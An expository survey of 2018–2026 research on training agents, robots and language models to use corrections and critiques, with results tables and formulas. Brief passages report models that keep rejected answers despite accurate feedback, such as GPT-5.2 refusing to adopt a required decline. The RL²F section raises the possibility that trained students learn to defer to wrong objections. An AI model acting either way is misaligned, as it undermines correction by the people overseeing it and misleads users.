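An agent that has become better at using corrections shows the improvement on tasks it has never seen. Obeying one correction, such as an instruction to turn round, isn't enough to show this. Let $S_k$ be the share of new tasks that an agent completes after $k$ corrections, so that $S_0$ is its success rate without help and $S_k - S_0$ is the gain from corrections. Training can raise $S_0$, which means the agent needs less help, or $S_k - S_0$, which means it benefits more from help. A higher $S_k$ alone doesn't show which of these happened.

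Agents that start from different levels also have different amounts of room to improve. It is then fairer to compare the share of failures that the corrections repair,

$$\frac{S_k - S_0}{1 - S_0}.$$

Training an agent to use corrections involves one learning process inside another, called *meta-learning*. In the inner loop, the agent attempts a task, receives a correction and tries again, without changing its network. The outer loop changes the network so that the inner loop works better across many tasks. The agent may not retain any information from a task's corrections after the task ends, but it may still get better at using later corrections.

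### Guiding Policies with Language

Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, built an early agent of this kind out of three modules. The instruction module turns the instruction into a vector. The correction module combines each earlier attempt $\tau_j$ with the correction $c_j$ that followed it, and then averages over all $n$ attempts:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(g(\tau_j),\, h(c_j)\big),$$

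where $f$, $g$ and $h$ are small networks. The policy module receives both vectors and the current observation, and chooses an action. Pairing each correction with its own attempt gives the agent the context it needs to interpret the words, though the average discards the order in which the corrections came.

The training loop needs an expert for every training task. Co-Reyes and colleagues produced these experts by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that measured progress. The loop then runs as follows:

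1. The agent attempts a task with only the instruction.
2. The expert labels every situation the agent got into with the action it would have taken there.
3. A script compares the attempt with the task and writes a correction.
4. The agent tries again with the old attempt and the correction as extra input, and the expert labels the new attempt too. This continues for up to five corrections.
5. The agent trains to imitate the labels from all the tasks, and the cycle starts again.

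This is a version of DAgger, an established method in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. The agent therefore practises on the mistakes it makes. It learns by imitation, and reward affects it only through the experts.

One test environment is a building with six rooms behind coloured doors. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" leaves out which rooms the objects are in, and the agent can't see through closed doors. A script divides each task into five subgoals (enter the blue room, pick up the triangle, leave, enter the purple room, go to the square), and the correction names the first one that the agent missed. In the other environment, a robotic gripper pushes a block towards a target that the instruction describes only roughly. Corrections in this environment include "Move a little left", "Move closer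 to the pink block" and "Touch the red block".

| Corrections received | Rooms: subgoals completed | Blocks: distance to target closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7% | 65% |
| 1 | 46% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 84% |
| 3 | 73% | 85% |
| 4 | 77% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 90% |

These are averages over five training runs, on tasks the agent hadn't trained on. A similar agent that received all five subgoals at the start completed 73%, so getting the same information piece by piece, when it was needed, worked better. The corrected agent was still far from efficient. The instruction already names the object and the destination and leaves out only the two rooms, so a perfect agent would finish after two corrections.

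The corrections in the rooms are also close to hints. "Enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before, and only the script's choice of sentence depends on the attempt. When Co-Reyes and colleagues removed the agent's record of earlier attempts, its score after five corrections fell only from 82% to 77%. Removing all corrections except the latest lowered the score further, to 63%, because the agent then tended to undo its own progress. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can collect information over several attempts, but weaker evidence that it can interpret words in light of what it did. The agent does need to interpret words this way to follow "Move a little left", a correction from the block-pushing task. It improved at that task, but Co-Reyes and colleagues ran these ablations only in the rooms.

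Another of their tests suggests that the context was an obstacle. They replaced the usual corrections with bare verdicts, such as "you are in the wrong room". To benefit from these, the agent has to remember which room it was in and rule that room out. With six rooms, an agent that did so would enter the right one after two or three mistakes on average. The trained agent completed 7% of the subgoals after one such correction and 9% after five. With compass directions ("goal room is southwest"), it completed 56%.

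On a new task, five corrections helped this agent about as much as more than 1,000 attempts helped an agent learning the task from scratch by reinforcement learning. But training the agent in the rooms took 51,000 scripted corrections and an expert for each of 1,700 tasks. If each expert needed about as much training as learning a new task from scratch, the method starts to save training overall after a little more than 1,700 new tasks.

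### Corrections for robots

Early systems for spoken corrections used shared control, in which a remark such as "no, to the right" adjusts the robot's movement while the robot works. This requires a person in every episode. Around 2024, several groups trained robot policies on corrections such as "move arm left". This training can improve the policy, but *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that one well-known system of this type needs custom data and extra training.

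Most current robot policies are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They train on instructions, so a correction is unfamiliar input even when every word in it is familiar. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in simulation by adding an unknown offset to every movement of a robot arm, which keeps pushing it off course. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compares the commanded movements with the actual ones and writes a correction such as "push right, slightly". When the researchers simply added the correction to the policy's instruction, success under a random offset fell from 42% to 16%. The policy moved the same way when the correction named the opposite direction, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its meaning.

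Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy to read corrections. The robot practises under various offsets, and the target for each movement is the policy's own plan minus the offset the language model estimated. In half of the training samples, they swap in a correction for a different offset and change the target movement to match. The same camera image then appears with different corrections and targets, so the policy can only fit the targets by reading the text. This adapts the swap test, which measures an agent's use of language, for training. Success rose to 84% under random offsets, and from 9% to 87% under a constant one. In a smaller run, adding the swaps raised success from 56% to 80% under random offsets and from 47% to 82% under constant ones. Success fell from 96% to 89% when there was no offset to correct.

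Sometimes the difficulty is a robot's position rather than the language. When a simulated user changed the task after a robot had started, its trained policy completed the new task in only 7% of episodes, because the half-finished job had left the robot in positions the policy had never seen in training. Making the robot retrace its movements before following the new instruction raised the completion rate to 91%.

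*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler approach on a physical robot, leaving the policy unchanged. A person watches one failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a brief adjustment, which the robot adds to its movements at that moment in every later attempt. After the experimenters moved the robot's base, this raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 attempts to all 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30.

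Kwon and colleagues had expected that pattern. They sorted the failures of two policies on simulated tasks and found that the robot went for the right target with a movement of the wrong size in fewer than a quarter of the failing instructions. In the rest, it had misunderstood the task, chosen the wrong object or abandoned the plan, which a small push can't repair. Because the correction is "replayed, never learned", as Kwon and colleagues put it, the push can also do harm when the robot hasn't made the mistake. In one simulated microwave task, replaying the same correction in all 50 episodes fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures. A correction that ignores what the agent has just done is wrong much of the time, and the robot can't tell when, because the policy never reads the sentence.

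### Language models that keep their answers

The 2018 agent could not interpret any words before training. A language model can already interpret a correction such as "you made a sign error in the second step", so one might expect it to use corrections well without further training.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) tested this under conditions that favoured the models. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the right answer and, for some tests, the full solution, but a filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. Each model had up to ten rounds.

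Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would have reached if it had acted on all the feedback. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the ceiling on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

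On GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. This result is worse than it looks, because each question has four options, and a model that eliminated one option per round would get every question right by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options over many rounds of being told they were wrong.

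They also had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test, it attributed 63 to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. The category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes cases where the model accepts the correction but gets the remaining algebra wrong, as well as cases where it ignores the correction.

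Part of the problem is that models repeat earlier answers. When Jiang and colleagues generated 25 answers per round and discarded those the model had already tried, scores improved but stayed below the ceiling. The researchers found no good explanation for the remaining gap. Resistance to correction didn't depend on the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of steps required, and different models got stuck on different questions.

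### Tests of models from 2026

Those models are now old, and some newer ones repeat themselves far less. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in October 2026, giving feedback after every failed attempt. On programming problems, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash and 6% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 were identical to the previous attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

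However, a model can change its answer without using the correction. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions across four benchmarks, and it rated 44% as dealing with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. In one task, a model playing an adviser on side jobs was supposed to decline other topics, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question. After each round of feedback that it should have declined, it kept the answer and recommended a different side job, such as live event painting or pet portraits. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. Many revisions that dealt with all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

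The same experiments suggest that using corrections is a separate skill. Yen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from four more attempts with feedback and from four fresh attempts without any. Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08, so models that gained more from fresh attempts did not tend to gain more from attempts with feedback.

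A model can also fail to improve because the critique is poor. On a benchmark with detailed grading criteria, models fixed 36.5% of the failed requirements by starting over, 36.8% after a critique from a model that didn't have the criteria, and 73.8% after a critique from one that did.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, submit up to 999 answers to a problem. In one condition, they gave the models very simple feedback by telling them whether each answer was right. Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and on a software-engineering benchmark. The researchers stopped an attempt whenever a model gave three equivalent answers in a row, because it could otherwise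 waste its budget on near-identical submissions.

### Feedback from users

The feedback in these tests came from software that knew the answer or the grading criteria. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, also used remarks that people had made in real conversations with chatbots. For comparison, they planted errors in good answers, such as by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and generated feedback that explained how to fix the errors. They asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve each answer, with and without the feedback. The last column applies the formula for repaired failures.

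| Model and type of error | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 36% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the small model benefits more from feedback, and it does gain more percentage points. But the large model corrected at least as large a share of its initial failures, and a much larger share in real conversations. Real users rarely say how to fix a mistake, so the small model may have identified the complaint without being able to correct the problem.

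Part of the gain came from the models being told that something was wrong, and the rest came from the feedback's content. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the models only that the answer contained a problem produced about a third of the improvement that full feedback did, for both models.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A language model classified each problem as gone or still present, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

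Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason why user feedback had seemed unhelpful in earlier studies. They took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. For the large model's revisions in real conversations, the judge chose the fixed one just 34% of the time. It tended to favour changes of style over content. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a model could lose reward for using a correction well.

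### Training with a better-informed teacher

Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid that problem by training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In February 2026 they published RL²F (reinforcement learning with language feedback), a method that rewards agents for using corrections.

The student and the teacher can be the same model. The teacher simply knows more, because it sees the reference solution or the results of the tests that a piece of code has to pass. The student attempts a problem. If the checker rejects the answer, the teacher comments on the mistake without giving the solution away, and the student tries again:

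$$u^{T}_{t+1} \sim \pi_T(\,\cdot \mid o_t, k), \qquad u^{S}_{t+1} \sim \pi_S(\,\cdot \mid o_t, u^{T}_{t+1}).$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $k$ is the teacher's private information, and $u^T$ and $u^S$ are what the teacher and the student write. The student gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns, and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward for agreeing with the teacher. The loop resembles the one from 2018 but needs no expert to label every action.

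Like the hints in SAGE, the teacher's comments let the student learn from problems it would otherwise fail on every attempt. With these comments, some of the conversations end in a correct answer, and training can reinforce whatever the student did differently in those.

The teacher might give away the answer and the student might simply copy it. To check for this, Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's messages for the solution and had a language model look for disguised versions. They found a leak in 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models. But the check covers only complete solutions. In one published conversation, the teacher says that a particular term in an equation shouldn't be there, which leaves the student considerably less to work out.

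### What the training changed

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics problems. On HardMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems, its accuracy over several turns came close to that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then tested it, again with a teacher, on abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), competitive programming (Codeforces) and puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini), all areas where it had received no such training.

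| Test with a teacher | Before training | After single-turn training | After RL²F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

Standard single-turn training, which gives the model one attempt per problem and rewards a correct answer, made no noticeable difference to any of these scores. That makes sense if using corrections is a separate skill, since a model trained on single attempts never receives a correction. The size of the transfer is less certain, because Linguini accounts for two-thirds of the average gain of seven points, and the gains of three to four points on the other tests have no reported error margins.

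These scores mix success on the first attempt with success after corrections. Experiments with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, separate the two better. On competition mathematics, single-turn training and RL²F gave about the same accuracy on the first attempt ($S_0$), but the gap between them widened with every correction, so $S_k - S_0$ was larger for RL²F.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, reports that the widening gap remained when the single-turn method got four times as many attempts per problem to make up for the extra text in conversations. The student trained on conversations of at most four turns but kept improving for up to ten. Training on mathematics helped the model use corrections to its code, and training on code helped with mathematics. A stronger teacher gave more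 useful comments at test but made little difference as a training partner, so the student doesn't seem to need an expert to practise with to learn the skill.

Cook and colleagues also measured the probability the student model gave to the right answer after each comment. In a model trained on successful conversations, this probability rose during the conversation, while the untrained model showed no clear trend. Because the measurement doesn't depend on whether an attempt happens to succeed, it is probably the most direct evidence that training changed how the model takes in corrections.

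The benefit extended to conversations without corrections. When a simulated user revealed mathematics problems one piece at a time, the untrained Gemma model solved 62.7% of them. Single-turn training raised this to 63.7%, and training with a teacher raised it to 69.9%. Klissarov and colleagues' Gemini model also improved at several games and puzzles with no teacher present. Its score at finding its way through mazes, for example, rose from 75% to 87.5%. Its average over ten such tasks rose from 46.9% to 51.7%, though it got slightly worse at editing code.

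To explain the change, Klissarov and colleagues compare conversations from before and after training. In one, the model had to find how an equation's solution behaves far from the origin. The untrained model wrote that it should stick with its answer, repeated it, and after another comment repeated it again without reasoning. The trained model changed its approach after each comment and was right on the third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues call the untrained model's behaviour a lack of "in-context plasticity".

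The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received different comments. The teacher's first comment to the untrained model identified the mistaken assumption, but its second suggested adding a smaller term to the answer. The question asked only for the largest term, so following that advice would have produced the same answer again. A count of repeated answers over the whole test set would be stronger evidence than selected conversations. A student trained by a teacher who knows the solution may also learn to give way to anyone who objects. Klissarov and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and the section on agents that ignore or wrongly trust what they hear covers deference to wrong critiques.

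Their last experiment removes the teacher. During training, the student also learns to predict the teacher's comments from the failed attempt alone, without seeing the solution. At test, the student alternates between answering and criticising its own answer. RL from Text Feedback, which the next section covers, also trains a model to predict critiques.

The self-correcting model did better than the one whose teacher had the solution. This is surprising, because a critic who knows the answer should be more useful. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the teacher's comments had trained the model to judge its own answers, which kept it from getting stuck repeating itself. The scoring may also have helped. If the test counted a problem as solved once any attempt was right, as their main measure does, a model could raise its score by varying its answers, even if it criticized them poorly.

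## Performing well once the hints stop

Nearly all the agents in the last section had someone to correct them during testing, but outside a test that help is often missing. People who ask a language model a question usually want a good answer straight away, and a household robot is of limited use if its owner has to keep correcting it. An agent can learn to act well while it receives hints and corrections without getting much better at acting well once they stop.

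### Two objectives

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, put both goals into formulas. A model receives a problem $x_0$ and writes an answer $y_0$. A critic replies with a comment $c_0$. The model then receives a longer prompt $x_1$, which contains the problem, the answer and the comment, and writes a revised answer $y_1$. A checker scores every answer against the original problem, which gives the reward $R(x_0, y)$. The *multi-turn objective* adds up the rewards of all $H$ attempts, while the *single-turn objective* counts only an answer that the model writes without feedback:

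$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R(x_0, y_h)\right], \qquad J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0, y)\big].$$

Song and colleagues point out that the multi-turn objective would still make sense if every critique were replaced with meaningless words, and that a model trained on it might learn to ignore critiques. For example, with two attempts at each problem, a model that always fails at first and always succeeds after a critique earns an average total reward of 1 per problem. So does a model that ignores critiques and gets each attempt right half the time. The multi-turn objective therefore rates them equally, while on the single-turn objective the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

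The multi-turn objective includes the reward for the first attempt, so training on it can still improve first attempts. However, the critique arrives after the first attempt. The model can use it as context for the second attempt, but nothing in the training connects it to what the model should have written in the first. This fits a result from the previous section, where Klissarov and colleagues' small model made first attempts about as good as those of a model trained without a teacher.

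### Training the first attempt on the revised one

Song and colleagues propose two ways to make that connection. The first is *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own better-informed answers:

1. The model makes eight first attempts at a problem.
2. The critic comments on each of them.
3. The model revises each attempt with the comment in its prompt.
4. The checker scores all the answers.
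5. Training changes the probability that the model gives each revised answer when it sees *only the original problem*.

In the last step, the update for a group of $N$ revised answers is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_1^i \mid x_0\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A_i$ is the advantage. The prompt in step 3 tells the model to write a fresh solution and not to mention the critique. Otherwise, it would learn to refer to critiques that it never received. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues alongside this.

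The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revised answers as the baseline, but this works poorly when the critic is good. Suppose two of the eight first attempts were right, for an average reward of 0.25.

| Revised answers that are right | Advantage of a right / wrong answer, revised-answer baseline | Advantage of a right / wrong answer, first-attempt baseline |
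| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 / none wrong | +0.75 / none wrong |

In the last row, the critic has fixed every mistake, so the model has eight correct solutions to learn from. But the usual baseline makes every advantage zero, as in any GRPO group with identical results. If each revised answer has a 95% chance of being right, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. It happens more often as the feedback gets better, so the model learns less from it. With the first-attempt average as the baseline, the signal disappears only when the model no longer needs the critique.

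One could also subtract the reward of the attempt that each answer revises. Song and colleagues rejected this because a single attempt is a noisier baseline than the average of eight. It would also give no credit to correct revisions of attempts that were already correct.

The model wrote the revised answers after reading a critique, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard fix is to weight each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. On AIME problems, each token was only about 14% more likely with the critique, but over an answer of about 1,100 tokens this multiplies to a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Such extreme weights make training unstable, so Song and colleagues omit the weights and accept some bias.

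Without the weights, the choice of baseline also affects what the model learns. Using the lower first-attempt average adds a general push to imitate revised answers, and the strength of this push equals, on average, the improvement from the critiques. The push fades as first attempts catch up with the revised answers.

### Predicting the critique

The second method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to write the critic's comment itself. The model sees a problem and its own answer, and training lowers

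$$\ell(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} -\log \pi\big(c_h \mid x_h, y_h\big)\right],$$

which is large when the model gives the actual comment a low probability. Multi-turn reinforcement learning continues alongside. Training treats the answer as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by writing answers that are easy to criticise.

It isn't obvious that predicting critiques should improve the answers, but the argument for it resembles the one for Dynalang's prediction of future observations. Every word of a critique gives the network something to learn from, even when the answer earned no reward. Song and colleagues show that if a model solves one problem in a thousand, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the update from rewards, whereas a critique is available after each attempt. To predict that a critic will object to a circular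 argument, the network has to represent the circularity somehow, and it can use the same representation when it writes an answer.

The mathematical analysis supports only part of this. It shows that predicting critiques can change internal representations that rewards barely affect early in training, but Song and colleagues state that it doesn't prove that rewards increase. Experimental support comes from other research. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to critique solutions got better at answering questions directly, without separate training on answers.

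### Results without feedback

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model almost thirty times its size. The critic saw the problem and the learner's answer, but no reference solution, and wrote a critique of up to 200 words. At test time, the learner received only the problem.

In one of the tasks, Knights and Knaves, each of five people on an island always lies or always tells the truth, and the learner has to work out who is who from what they say. In one first attempt, the learner concluded that Avery was truthful because Avery had called Lucas truthful, and the critic objected that this was circular. The other two puzzles are Binary Matrix, where the learner has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and a maze, where it has to find the shortest route. For mathematics, Song and colleagues used two training collections, DAPO and DeepMath.

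| First attempts that are right | Before training | GRPO, single-turn | GRPO, multi-turn with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
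| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

No model gets any help at test time, so comparing the two GRPO columns with the last two properly tests whether the models internalised feedback. On Knights and Knaves, critiques made no measurable difference to first attempts when the learner only used them as context. The two GRPO models scored two points apart, which is well within sampling error with 200 test puzzles. Each of the new methods more than doubled the score.

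Binary Matrix is an exception that Song and colleagues don't explain. Ordinary multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy on it to 95%, compared with 12.5% for single-turn training. The same network produces first attempts and revisions, so a procedure it learns while revising may carry over to first attempts. *Progress-SQL* (2026) reports something similar for database queries. After training with diagnostic feedback over several turns, its models made fewer structural errors on first attempts without feedback. The finding of little gain therefore holds for two of the three puzzles and most of the mathematics, but not for every task.

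The gains in mathematics are much smaller, between 2 and 8 points on MATH500 over single-turn GRPO. The AIME gains are at most three points, or less than one problem. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that AIME scores can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds. Song and colleagues averaged over 32 answers per problem, which reduces the noise, but they report no error margins. The gains are more credible because the learner is a Llama model. Robert and Qader note that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that researchers haven't seen with Llama.

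In story writing, where a language model gave marks out of 10, self-distillation scored 8.80 and feedback modelling 8.40, compared with 6.83 for single-turn GRPO.

### Whether the words mattered

To find out how much the explanations contributed, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. The critic's instructions asked for such a verdict in every critique, so this control removed only the explanation. Self-distillation did clearly worse with verdicts alone on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For multi-turn GRPO on Knights and Knaves, the full critiques improved second attempts, but first attempts were about equally good with either kind of feedback, as one would expect if the model had never internalised the explanations.

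The critiques sometimes included the solution. In one published maze, the critic listed every cell on the route, and the learner's second attempt was exactly that route. This can't inflate the test scores directly, because the learner has no critic at test time, but it means some of the learner's training solutions came from a far larger model. The multi-turn GRPO learner also had a critic but scored only 35.2% on Knights and Knaves, so access to a stronger model doesn't explain the result by itself. Song and colleagues didn't compare their method with training the learner on the larger model's own solutions, which would have been useful.

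### Scoring the old attempt again

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking the model for a revised answer. Their method, SDPO, shows the model its feedback and has it re-score the attempt it already made, one token at a time. A possible token $v$ at position $t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

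where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. The advantage is negative if the token looks worse in the light of the feedback. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its code included $n$. After the feedback "Don't include n", the probabilities shifted mainly in the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token of the answer the same advantage.

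On 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with the method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. The feedback consisted of error messages and, if the model had solved the problem in another attempt, that solution. In a shorter run, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The error messages therefore helped a good deal, but mostly when combined with a correct solution.

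This approach relies on the model understanding the feedback well enough to find its own mistake. The approach's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. Song and colleagues also point out that error messages, unlike most human feedback, are usually still available at test time, so a programming agent has less need to learn to work without them.

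Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, tried a method closer to self-distillation on tasks where answers are harder to check, such as playing a fictional character or imitating a particular user. They pool the first and revised attempts in a single GRPO group. In the earlier example with two correct first attempts and eight correct revisions, the average of all sixteen attempts is 0.625, so the signal doesn't vanish. Without feedback at test time, their model averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. The score on one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs rose from 0.82 to 0.93, but scores on two of the ten tasks fell slightly.

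### A commercial coding model

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, uses the technique to train its coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent calling a tool that doesn't exist. The agent gets an error message and carries on, and because one attempt may include hundreds of tool calls, the mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, in this case a list of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor then trains the model so that its probabilities at that turn without the hint move towards its probabilities with the hint. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that the announcement cites two papers on self-distillation.

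Cursor used this method for coding style and communication too, but gives no figure for its effect. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its overall improvement is weak evidence that the hints helped.

Calling a nonexistent tool is an easy case because the error message appears immediately after the mistake. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) deals with errors that result from a much earlier decision. There, a model reads the finished attempt and writes a diagnosis for each turn. The teacher for a turn sees only that turn's diagnosis, not the later events, which the agent couldn't have known about when it acted.

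### Lessons that can't be internalised

Some hints can't improve performance after they stop, whatever the training method. Suppose the household robot has to find bowls that could be in any of four cupboards each time. With the hint, it goes straight to the right cupboard. If training makes the robot without the hint imitate the robot with it, it can at best learn to guess, picking each cupboard a quarter of the time. It may even get worse, because the robot with the hint never demonstrates how to search.

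Language models seem to have the same problem. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites research that attributes failures of self-distillation in mathematics to the student learning an average over teachers, each given information specific to its own problem. Other research it cites attributes them to the student no longer expressing doubt. A teacher that has been given the solution has little need to write "wait, let me check that", so its student stops writing it too, even though the student still needs to check. Robert and Qader report drops of up to 17% in models that reason at length, and say that self-distillation tends more generally to narrow the range of approaches a model will try.

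I would expect this to account for part of the gap between puzzles and mathematics in Song and colleagues' results.

The rules of Knights and Knaves never change, so an objection to circular reasoning applies to every puzzle. But a critique of a mathematics answer is often about one detail. In a published example, the critic pointed out that 54,872 + 1,969 is 56,841, a sum the learner will probably never need again.

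### Keeping a lesson in the prompt or in the weights

A lesson in the prompt affects the model only while it is there, and the model has to process it each time. Training the lesson into the weights makes it last and avoids that extra computation. Song and colleagues' second-attempt scores allow a rough comparison of the two.

| Answers that are right | Untrained, with a critique | Multi-turn GRPO, with a critique | Feedback modelling, no critique | Feedback modelling, with a critique |
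| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 11.9% | 63.6% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 83.6% | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 58.3% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 4.2% | 14.2% | 8.3% | 25.0% |

On the puzzles, the model that had internalised its feedback did better alone than the GRPO model did with a critic. It also used much less compute, since it wrote one answer and needed no comment from a model thirty times its size. In mathematics, having a critic present raised scores more than having trained with one. On MATH500, the untrained model with a critique slightly outscored the trained model without one. The last column shows that the model could still use more feedback after internalising it.

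A prompt alone can teach a model some lessons. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt without changing the model's weights. In story writing, it scored 8.25 using only 20 training examples, well above GRPO and close to the two new methods. On Knights and Knaves, it scored 5.5%, no better than the untrained model. Apparently, a prompt can convey what makes a good story, but it can't give a small model a deductive skill it lacks.

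Prompts also run out of room. Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B nine very hard programming problems and up to 2,750 attempts at each. When the model kept its feedback in the prompt, it found a solution in 35.6% of runs, and the prompt was full after about 1,000 attempts. Independent attempts without feedback succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and training on the feedback between attempts succeeded in 53.2%. The test covered only nine problems, and a model with room for a longer prompt might have done better. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a similar approach, which uses some extra training during use to let past experience influence an agent without filling its prompt.

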